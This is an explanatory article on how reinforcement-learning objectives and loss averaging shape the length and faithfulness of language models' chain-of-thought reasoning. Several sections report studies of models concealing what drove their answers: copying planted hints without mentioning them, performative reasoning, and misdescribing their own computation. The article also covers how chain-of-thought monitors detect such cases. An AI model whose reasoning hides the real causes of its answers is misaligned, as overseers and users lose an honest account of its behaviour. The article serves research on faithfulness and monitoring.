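# How reinforcement learning objectives shape the length and faithfulness of model reasoning

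## What do these training methods reward, and what counts as padded or unfaithful reasoning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text is called the chain of thought. People first produced it with prompts such as "think step by step", which led ordinary models to write out their steps and often improved their answers. Developers of reasoning models use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, to make the model reason at length before it answers.

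A model's reasoning text helps it reach right answers, and people read the text to find out why the model answered as it did. Training usually rewards only the first use, and most questions about overlong or misleading reasoning arise from this.

### How a reward changes the text

For a maths problem, for example, the training program samples several complete responses from the model, called rollouts, each containing reasoning and an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16 rollouts per question. Each rollout gets a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward for the same question, to get the rollout's advantage. If 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and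 the model learns nothing from that question.

The policy gradient is the rule that turns advantages into changes in the model. It raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it for the tokens in the others:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

Here *q* is the question, *o* is a rollout and *o<sub>t</sub>* is its *t*-th token. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to that token after everything before it, and *A(o)* is the advantage. Algorithms used in practice, such as GRPO, which DeepSeek used, build on this formula by rescaling the advantage and limiting the size of each update.

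This formula applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so a sentence that settled the answer gets the same advantage as one that did nothing. Over many rollouts, the updates to a useless sentence should roughly cancel, because it appears in both right and wrong responses. The formula alone therefore shouldn't make useless text grow. If such text does grow, the cause must be the reward or the way a particular algorithm adds up the loss.

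### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a rule checked the final answer to each maths problem against the known answer, and a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags.

Much of what people want from a model has no answer that a program can check. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) covers these cases with a reward model, a second network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Its score serves as the reward, but its predictions get worse on text unlike the examples it learned from. RLHF therefore usually adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and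 colleagues, 2025) explains. A rule-based checker doesn't have this weakness, so RLVR can drop the penalty.

Neither kind of reward normally depends on whether the reasoning is a true account of how the model got its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought under outcome-only training to the model's internal activations, because training shapes each only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. Since this training does not reward reasoning for looking good, the reasoning may show intentions that a final answer would conceal. However, the training does not reward honest reasoning either. Because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to score well with a reward model may also alter the reasoning.

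Many developers mix the two methods. In the last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, one reward model scored only the final summary for helpfulness, and another scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmful content. Another reward was based on the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. So some of the training acted directly on the chain of thought, but for safety and readability.

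An outcome reward can reinforce a shortcut that the model's reasoning doesn't disclose. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on arithmetic questions with a hint attached, and 75% of the hints were correct. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more often as training went on, while its reasoning seldom mentioned the hint. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, which is what a model would score by copying the hint every time. Copying the hint earned the same reward whether or not the reasoning disclosed it.

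### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses

Much of the interest in reasoning length comes from R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI trained it from a base model, which had learned to continue text but had no training as an assistant, using only the rule-based rewards. Over training, first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew steadily longer. The count of reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, and one intermediate version wrote of an "aha moment" partway through an algebra problem. DeepSeek-AI interpreted these changes as the model learning to reflect, and described the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

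That reading became common, but some details fit it badly. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the developers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in length and accuracy to this change. Use of the word "wait", which had been occasional, spiked after about step 8,000. Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero's base model on 500 maths problems and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but its self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also argued that part of the extra length may come from how the algorithm averages its loss.

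### Length, dependence and honest reporting

A reader of a long response may also assume that the model needed all that text and that the text shows how it reached the answer. Either assumption can be wrong without the other. An example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps separate them. The task is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically squares the legs, adds the squares to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and then adds the sides, 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

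Length is the easy property to observe. The solution could take two lines, or sixty if the model repeatedly checks the square root of 169. Text is padding if removing it wouldn't make the answer worse. A sixty-line solution isn't necessarily padded, because some problems need that much work.

Dependence means that the answer follows from the written reasoning. Suppose someone changes 169 to 196 in the reasoning and lets the model continue. If the model then writes 14 for the hypotenuse and 31 for the perimeter, its answer depends on the written reasoning. If it still answers 30, it got the answer another way, perhaps from memory, since the 5-12-13 triangle is familiar. Barez and colleagues describe a similar mismatch that occurs without anyone editing the reasoning, in which a model calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then uses 13 when adding up the sides and never mentions the correction.

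A model reports its reasoning honestly if it names what drove its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt containing the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the planted line. A reader then sees a worked solution with an addition error and cannot tell that the error came from the prompt.

These properties can occur in any combination. Reasoning can be long and still be used, as when each of the sixty lines feeds the next and an early error carries through to the end. It can also be short and unfaithful: "The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 32" takes one line and hides the planted sum. Barez and colleagues report a real case, from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used both features that act like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size and features that calculate. When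 asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Because it gave that description on request, the case is evidence about self-explanation in general more than about reasoning written before an answer.

Reasoning can also influence a model's answer and still be incomplete. Suppose the prompt mentions a professor who believes the answer is 32, and the model then writes that the hypotenuse is 15 and adds 5 + 12 + 15 = 32. If the same reasoning still leads to 32 when placed under the question without the professor, the text influenced the answer, but it leaves out why the hypotenuse came to 15. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked for this pattern in small open models. They collected reasoning that a model had written under a professor's hint without mentioning the hint, attached it to the question with the hint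 removed, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer. The effect was distinguishable from zero for every model and task they tried with this hint.

Faithfulness usually means the link between the text and its causes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adopt an older definition, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez and colleagues split this into four conditions. Each step should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the text should disclose every important cause, and the logic should be sound. They are less strict about the last condition because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. By their account, the professor case is unfaithful because the text omits an important cause. Zaman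 and Srivastava would call it incomplete, because any short narrative of a vast computation must leave things out. Part of this dispute is about terminology, since the omission is a failure either way for someone who reads the reasoning to catch a hidden influence.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "performative reasoning" for text that a model goes on generating after it has become strongly confident of its final answer, without revealing that confidence. In the triangle example, the model's reasoning would be performative if it had settled on 30 by the second line and then written "Wait, could it be 31?" Such text is often padding too, but the objection here is that it makes the model seem more undecided than it is.

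Monitorability is the degree to which someone with access to a model's reasoning, often a second model acting as a monitor, can predict specified properties of the first model's behaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) adopts roughly this definition from Guan and colleagues. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that in September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for its model GPT-6 Astra.

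Evidence that reasoning is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of security analyses written by a DeepSeek model, together with the code and a reference answer. The jury's grades matched those of human experts on 42% of the analyses, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Its failure is weak evidence about whether the reasoning was faithful, since the jury could have judged the analyses against the reference answer either way. In a second study, a monitor identified the cases where a hint had changed the answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success provides no evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

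### Three basic tests

Nobody can read a model's computation directly and compare it with the written reasoning, so researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues introduced two of the basic interventions in 2023, testing a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the early answering test, the experimenters cut off the reasoning after zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the answer after two sentences already matches the answer after six, the last four did not change it. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

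In the corruption test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one example, the correct reasoning calculates 24% of 30% as 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was still on the list. The model's answer plainly depended on the corrupted reasoning. Replacing the whole chain of thought with dots is a cruder version of the same test.

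Both tests measure whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues are careful not to equate with faithfulness. A model can settle on an answer first and still describe correctly how it got there. Its reasoning can also leave something out even when the answer depends on it.

The hint test checks whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. It builds on 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who, among other things, arranged example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. In a common version described by Zaman and Srivastava, the experimenter asks a question and notes the answer, then picks a different option at random and asks again, starting with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option are counted, because in those the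 hint demonstrably had an effect. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found scores from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These tests can give different results for the same text. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments, on three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the switched cases as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced the reasoning in those cases with dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases, and in one setting in 60%. Where the answer changed, the model had been using reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful. The automatic judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against human labels, but the conclusion held when they repeated the comparison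 on texts that contained no word of the hint.

When Zaman and Srivastava drew 16 responses per question instead of one, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for one model. That chance barely changed for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. One response that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that the model never discloses it, though anyone monitoring a deployed model will usually have only one response to read.

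Even within the hint test, the measured faithfulness rate depends on the classifier. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 switched cases and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest rate came from a classifier that required the hint to play a substantive part in the reasoning, not just be mentioned in passing. Published figures for a single model can differ even more. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, while Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39% for the same model using different hints and a different classifier.

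No reference measurement exists to show which figure is right. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all existing metrics as proxies and recommends using several together. Davies and Bearman ask developers to do the same and to match each test to a particular fault: hint tests for justifications made up after the fact, corruption tests for text whose content the model does not use, and rewording tests for information hidden in the choice of words.

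## How does averaging the loss over tokens change response length?

The policy gradient by itself doesn't favor adding useless text. But training code has to combine the terms for thousands of tokens into one number, usually by averaging them, and the divisor determines how much each token counts. If the code divides by the response's own length, a token in a 400-token response counts a quarter as much as one in a 100-token response.

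Liu and colleagues argued that dividing each response's loss by its length may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer, because it weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Their argument about the mechanism is sound, but the same division can also shorten responses, depending on other parts of the training setup.

### The GRPO objective

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

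$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

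𝔼 is the average over training questions *q* and the groups of rollouts the model writes for them. *G* is the number of rollouts in a group, *o<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th rollout, *o<sub>i,t</sub>* is its *t*-th token and |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is its length in tokens. *R<sub>i</sub>* is the rollout's reward, and *S<sub>i</sub>* is the average of its tokens' contributions. *A<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage described earlier, except that GRPO also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

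The ratio *w<sub>i,t</sub>* is a token's probability under the current model, π<sub>θ</sub>, divided by its probability under π<sub>θold</sub>, the version that wrote the rollouts. It starts at 1 and drifts as updates accumulate. The clip function limits it to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become more than 20% more probable, because the objective then uses the clipped term, which is constant. A token with a negative advantage likewise stops contributing once it has become more than 20% less probable. The original GRPO also subtracts the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

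While the ratios are close to 1, clipping has no effect. The gradient is then the ordinary policy gradient with each token weighted by *A<sub>i</sub>* / (*G*|*o<sub>i</sub>*|), and the |*o<sub>i</sub>*| in that weight causes the length bias.

### Four rollouts and three divisors

Suppose the model writes four rollouts for one question. Two are right, at 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, at the same lengths. Each right rollout gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each right rollout and −1 for each wrong one.

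Two well-known variants of GRPO use a different divisor. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, compare the methods by writing *g<sub>i</sub>* for the summed gradient of rollout *i* before any division:

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{g_i}{|o_i|},\qquad g_{\text{DAPO}}=\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i |o_i|},\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\frac{1}{GM}\sum_{i=1}^{G}g_i$$

DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens. According to *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), the motive is that each token of a long response has so little influence under GRPO that the model may learn poorly from long, complex answers. Liu and colleagues' own correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant *M*, such as the maximum response length in tokens. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.5 and −0.5.

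With *M* set to 1,000, the weights per token are:

| Rollout | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0025 | +0.001 | +0.000125 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.000625 | +0.001 | +0.000125 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0025 | −0.001 | −0.000125 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.000625 | −0.001 | −0.000125 |

The sizes in the last column depend on the choice of *M*, and a different learning rate could offset them. For response length, the comparison within each column matters. Under GRPO, the short answers get four times the per-token weight of the long ones, whether that weight encourages a right answer or discourages a wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that training favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give every token in the group the same weight, apart from the sign.

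### Deriving the push on length

The table shows unequal weights, but unequal weights don't by themselves make responses longer or shorter. To see when they do, consider a single point in a response where the model either stops, with probability *p*, or goes on. The ordinary policy gradient changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{stop}]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid \text{continue}]\Big)$$

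Suppose the answer is already settled, so that further text would be padding and the expected advantage is the same number *a* either way. The bracket is then zero, and the update leaves the length alone. Dividing by the response's length changes the calculation. If the response has *L* tokens when it stops here and *L* + *k* tokens when it goes on, the push towards stopping becomes

$$p(1-p)\;a\left(\frac{1}{L}-\frac{1}{L+k}\right)$$

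The bracket is always positive. In the example, with *L* = 100 and *k* = 300, it is 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The sign therefore depends only on *a*, the expected advantage at that point in the response. If the attempt will probably succeed, *a* is positive and the update makes stopping more likely. If it will probably fail, *a* is negative and the update makes continuing more likely. The same reasoning applies to any choice that makes the response longer or shorter, such as writing "Wait" instead of stating the answer.

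The incentive to lengthen a failed response by a given number of tokens weakens as the response grows. Adding 100 tokens to a failed response of 100 tokens halves the penalty on each token, while adding 100 to one of 10,000 tokens lowers it by about 1%.

The effect on length can also cancel out. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage is zero before the model writes anything, and it stays zero until the text carries information about whether the attempt will succeed. In the example, the two rollouts that stop at token 100 have weights of +0.0025 and −0.0025, which cancel, and the weights of the two that continue cancel as well. If the model can't distinguish the four attempts up to that point, the update doesn't change how often it stops.

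So dividing the loss by the number of tokens affects length only to the extent that the model can predict whether its attempt will succeed. The model can probably do this in practice, since an attempt that has run into a contradiction looks different from one that has just checked its result. If so, training lengthens the attempts that are likely to fail and shortens those that are likely to succeed.

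These two changes needn't be equal in size. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that the shortest workable response will usually include some reasoning, because the model is unlikely to solve hard problems without any. Correct responses can therefore shrink only so far before they become incorrect, whereas incorrect responses can grow until they reach the length cap. This would give a net increase in length under GRPO, though the increase is much less certain than the table of weights might suggest.

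### Dividing by the total number of tokens

DAPO's divisor removes most of the incentive to lengthen wrong answers. If the 100-token wrong answer in the example grows to 400 tokens, the group's total rises from 1,000 to 1,300, and the penalty on each of the answer's tokens falls by 23%. Under GRPO, the same change cuts the per-token penalty by 75%. The remaining effect under DAPO shrinks as the total includes more rollouts.

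*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the opposite warning. It says that weighting every token equally lets long responses dominate the update and "quietly rewards length independent of correctness", and it recommends averaging within each response first, as GRPO does. Long responses do carry more total weight under DAPO. In the example, each 400-token rollout has a weight of 0.4 and each 100-token rollout has a weight of 0.1. But the long wrong answer has a negative advantage, so its extra weight counts against it. With equal weights per token, the calculation above contains no term for length, so long responses gain only if they are right more often than short ones, in which case length is not independent of correctness.

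A better-founded objection concerns the balance between right and wrong answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, rewrite the DAPO-style average as

$$J_{\text{token}}\ \propto\ \bar{T}_{+}\,\bar{\delta}_{+}-\bar{T}_{-}\,\bar{\delta}_{-}$$

Here *T̄*<sub>+</sub> and *T̄*<sub>−</sub> are the average lengths of the right and wrong rollouts, and the δ̄ terms are the average contributions of their tokens. If wrong answers are longer, they account for more of the update. Suppose both wrong answers in the example had 400 tokens. They would make up 800 of the 1,300 tokens, or 62% of the total weight, whereas GRPO would give the right and wrong answers 50% each. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents for visual tasks, makes the same point and adds that a few very long rollouts can dominate an update.

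Huang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, comparing token averaging with averaging within each response. They plotted the training loss for the larger model, which drifted well above zero under token averaging but stayed close to zero under averaging within each response. They attribute the drift to wrong answers being systematically longer. Neither rule was consistently more accurate. Token averaging gave the larger model higher peak accuracy on both training sets, while averaging within each response gave the smaller model higher accuracy at the end of training on both.

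This imbalance also exists in the undivided policy gradient, and therefore in Dr. GRPO. It affects how smoothly training runs, but it isn't a separate reason for responses to grow.

### Why developers divide by length at all

Dividing each response's loss by its length makes training less noisy. A longer response's gradient sums more random terms, so it varies more from sample to sample. He et al. had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer one maths question 128 times and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length. They calculated that GRPO's divisor gives updates with no more relative noise than DAPO's or Dr. GRPO's, and with less whenever response lengths differ.

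The next comparison varied the divisor and held the advantage formula fixed. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 81.1% accuracy with GRPO's divisor, 80.0% with DAPO's and 78.1% with Dr. GRPO's. On mathematics problems with the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 57.3%, 57.8% and 57.6%. Removing the division lowered accuracy somewhat on Countdown and made almost no difference on the mathematics problems.

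He and colleagues also call GRPO's divisor biased, but unlike Liu and colleagues, they mean that updates shrink as responses get longer, which slows learning late in training. Their calculation treats a response's length as unrelated to its gradient, so it cannot capture a bias that depends on whether long responses are right or wrong. Their method rescales the weights to add up to a constant. At its standard setting, it is "unbiased" in their sense but keeps the length bias, because it still weights each rollout in inverse proportion to its length. In the four-rollout example, short answers would count four times as much per token as long ones, as under GRPO.

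### The difficulty bias

Dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO also drops, changes how much each question counts. Suppose the model writes 16 rollouts. If 8 are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. If 1 or 15 are right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so dividing multiplies every advantage by about 4. The division therefore roughly doubles the weight of questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves, relative to questions it solves half the time.

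Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning code often rescales advantages, but usually by one factor for the whole batch, which leaves the balance between questions unchanged. A per-question factor is the same for right and wrong rollouts to that question, so it doesn't directly favour long or short answers. It could still change average length by shifting training towards questions that need longer answers.

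### Training runs with and without the division

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on competition-style maths problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. After the reward's growth slowed, responses kept getting longer only with GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, but its wrong answers were substantially shorter.

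Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and extra pretraining on mathematics. Under GRPO, its reward and response length rose together, as R1-Zero's had. Length grew much less under Dr. GRPO. They warn that the GRPO curve alone could give the false impression that long reasoning had emerged.

This is the most direct evidence that the GRPO formula lengthens responses. But Dr. GRPO drops both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing by length. The timing of the lengthening and its concentration in wrong answers fit the length division better, since there is no obvious reason why dividing by the standard deviation would lengthen wrong answers in particular.

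Liu and colleagues also found the flaw in code for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO's formula sums over tokens without dividing by response length, but all five open-source projects they checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by it. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where text fills a context of fixed size, so its length is a constant.

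The finding weakens one argument for taking R1-Zero's growth in response length at face value, which is that SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced it with PPO, so it wasn't a quirk of GRPO. Their code contained the same division, so they weren't an independent check. Defaults have since changed, at least in verl, where token averaging is the default in 2026, according to Huang and colleagues.

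### Which responses get longer?

If dividing the loss by response length causes responses to grow, wrong answers should get longer and right answers shorter. Samineni and colleagues measured the two separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter and then substantially longer, while right answers got slightly longer. They also trained a model only to imitate its own right answers, and its responses stayed about the same length. Length rose again when they added wrong answers back with a negative sign.

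The paper attributes the growth in response length to GRPO applying one advantage to every token in a response and dividing it by the response's length. Its experiments show that training on wrong answers matters, but every run that used wrong answers also divided by length, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

Wrong answers may also get longer because of a selection effect. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which tend to draw long responses. The average wrong answer would then get longer even if the model's response to each question stayed the same length. The imitation run is only a partial check on this because it solved 54% of the test problems, compared with 71% for GRPO, so its failures probably included more easy questions.

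In a smaller measurement, *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an early GRPO model, after 100 training steps, with a later one on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The average length of wrong answers rose from 281 tokens to 295, while that of right answers stayed at 212. The direction fits the bias, but the increase is only 5%. The GRPO models in that study solved between 80% and 90% of GSM8K, so the averages for wrong answers probably rest on at most about two dozen responses, and a few unusually long ones could account for the whole increase.

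Neither study found that correct answers got shorter. Something else may have offset that half of the effect, or the effect may have been weak.

### How clipping can reverse the direction

The clearest case of the division shortening responses involves GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a 2025 method that replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

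The objective doesn't visibly divide by length, but *s<sub>i</sub>* has 1/|*o<sub>i</sub>*| in its exponent. Taking the gradient brings that factor down in front, so each token again gets a weight proportional to *A<sub>i</sub>*/|*o<sub>i</sub>*|:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}s_iA_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

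GSPO therefore divides by response length, just as GRPO does. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads both images and text, changing only the loss function. Yet response length grew under GRPO and collapsed under GSPO.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute this to clipping. GSPO drops every token in a response from the update once the response's ratio, *s<sub>i</sub>*, has moved too far, whereas GRPO clips tokens one at a time, so a response usually keeps most of its influence. GSPO's limits are also uneven in the settings they report, where a wrong response drops out when its ratio has fallen by 0.2%, but a right one drops out only after its ratio has risen by 0.25%. By their account, this removes more wrong responses than right ones, so the right ones dominate the update.

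With all four rollouts in the update, the weights at token 100 cancel unless the model can tell good attempts from bad. If clipping removes both wrong answers, the remaining weights are +0.0025 on each token of the short right answer and +0.000625 on each token of the long one. Stopping at token 100 is then reinforced four times as strongly as continuing, even if the model can't tell which attempts will succeed. Over many updates, this would make responses steadily shorter. If clipping removed mostly right answers instead, responses would get longer for the same reason.

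Liu, Yin and colleagues also suggest that high accuracy leads to shorter responses and low accuracy to longer ones. Subtracting the group's average reward counts against this, because the advantages of right and wrong answers then sum to zero. If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, for example, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the 12 wrong ones about −0.58. Liu, Yin and colleagues accept much the same point for GRPO, where they judge the bias to be "not very significant" because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance.

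The clipping explanation fits the formulas, but the evidence for it is indirect. Training GSPO with equal limits, or counting how many right and wrong responses it clips, would test it more directly. The training data also mattered. The collapse occurred on questions about charts, diagrams and science, but when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics problems, GSPO's responses grew longer with the same loss and the same kind of clipping.

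Their remedy, LUSPO (length-unbiased sequence policy optimization), multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\cdot|o_i|\right]$$

LUSPO's extra factor cancels the 1/|*o<sub>i</sub>*| in the gradient, much as Dr. GRPO's constant does for GRPO, and this led to longer responses. On validation questions, a 7-billion-parameter text model averaged 3,940 tokens after training with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, while a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 and 6,757. LUSPO also had higher accuracy on the 2024 AIME, at 14.7% against 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6% against 76.7% for the larger.

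Removing the length division shortened wrong answers in Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiments but lengthened responses in the GSPO experiments. These results are compatible if the division amplifies whichever sign of advantage dominates the update, so that its effect on length can go either way.

### How much of the growth does the division explain?

Dividing each response's loss by its length probably explains a minor part of the growth in reasoning models' responses, mainly the late growth in wrong answers after accuracy has stopped improving. In Liu and colleagues' Qwen experiment, responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, while the reward was rising. That early growth needs another cause, such as the reward itself favouring longer solutions to a given problem.

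Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide a further, indirect check in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model only on its wrong answers, with negative advantages, and another only on its right answers. When they then limited responses to 8,192 tokens, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 5.3 percentage points for the model trained on wrong answers and 3.8 for the other, as one would expect if the first wrote longer responses. If the length division were the main reason for this gap, the gap should largely disappear under Liu and colleagues' corrected loss. With that loss, accuracy fell by 4.9 and 3.7 points, so most of the gap remained. Accuracy lost under a cap is a rough measure of length, and a gap of one or two points on 30 AIME problems is small even when averaged over 64 runs. Still, the result suggests that training against wrong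 answers affects long responses in some way that doesn't depend on the length division.

It is unknown how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from this averaging. The responses grew over a long run in which accuracy also rose steeply. Averaging pushes likely failures to be longer and likely successes to be shorter, so it probably did not cause that growth alone, because successes were becoming more common. It could have made the remaining failures longer. Measuring its effect would take a second run with a constant divisor and everything else unchanged.

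The bias is easier to look for in an ordinary training run. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to suspect the averaging rule if response length creeps up while accuracy stays flat, the pattern Liu and colleagues found under GRPO. Average length can hide the bias, since right and wrong answers may change length in opposite directions. It is better to plot their lengths separately, using a fixed set of questions that the model consistently gets right or consistently gets wrong, so that changes in which questions it fails don't distort the comparison.

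## Why does rewarding only correct answers lengthen reasoning?

The obvious candidate for the growth that remains without division by response length is a reward that depends only on the final answer.

### Extra tokens are free

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 80% of the time, and checking its work would raise this to 81% at a cost of 500 more tokens. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the check adds 0.01 to the expected reward, so training favours it. Training would favour it just as much if it took 5,000 tokens. The check stops paying only if the reward charges for tokens, and the break-even price is

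$$\frac{0.81-0.80}{500}=0.00002\ \text{per token}$$

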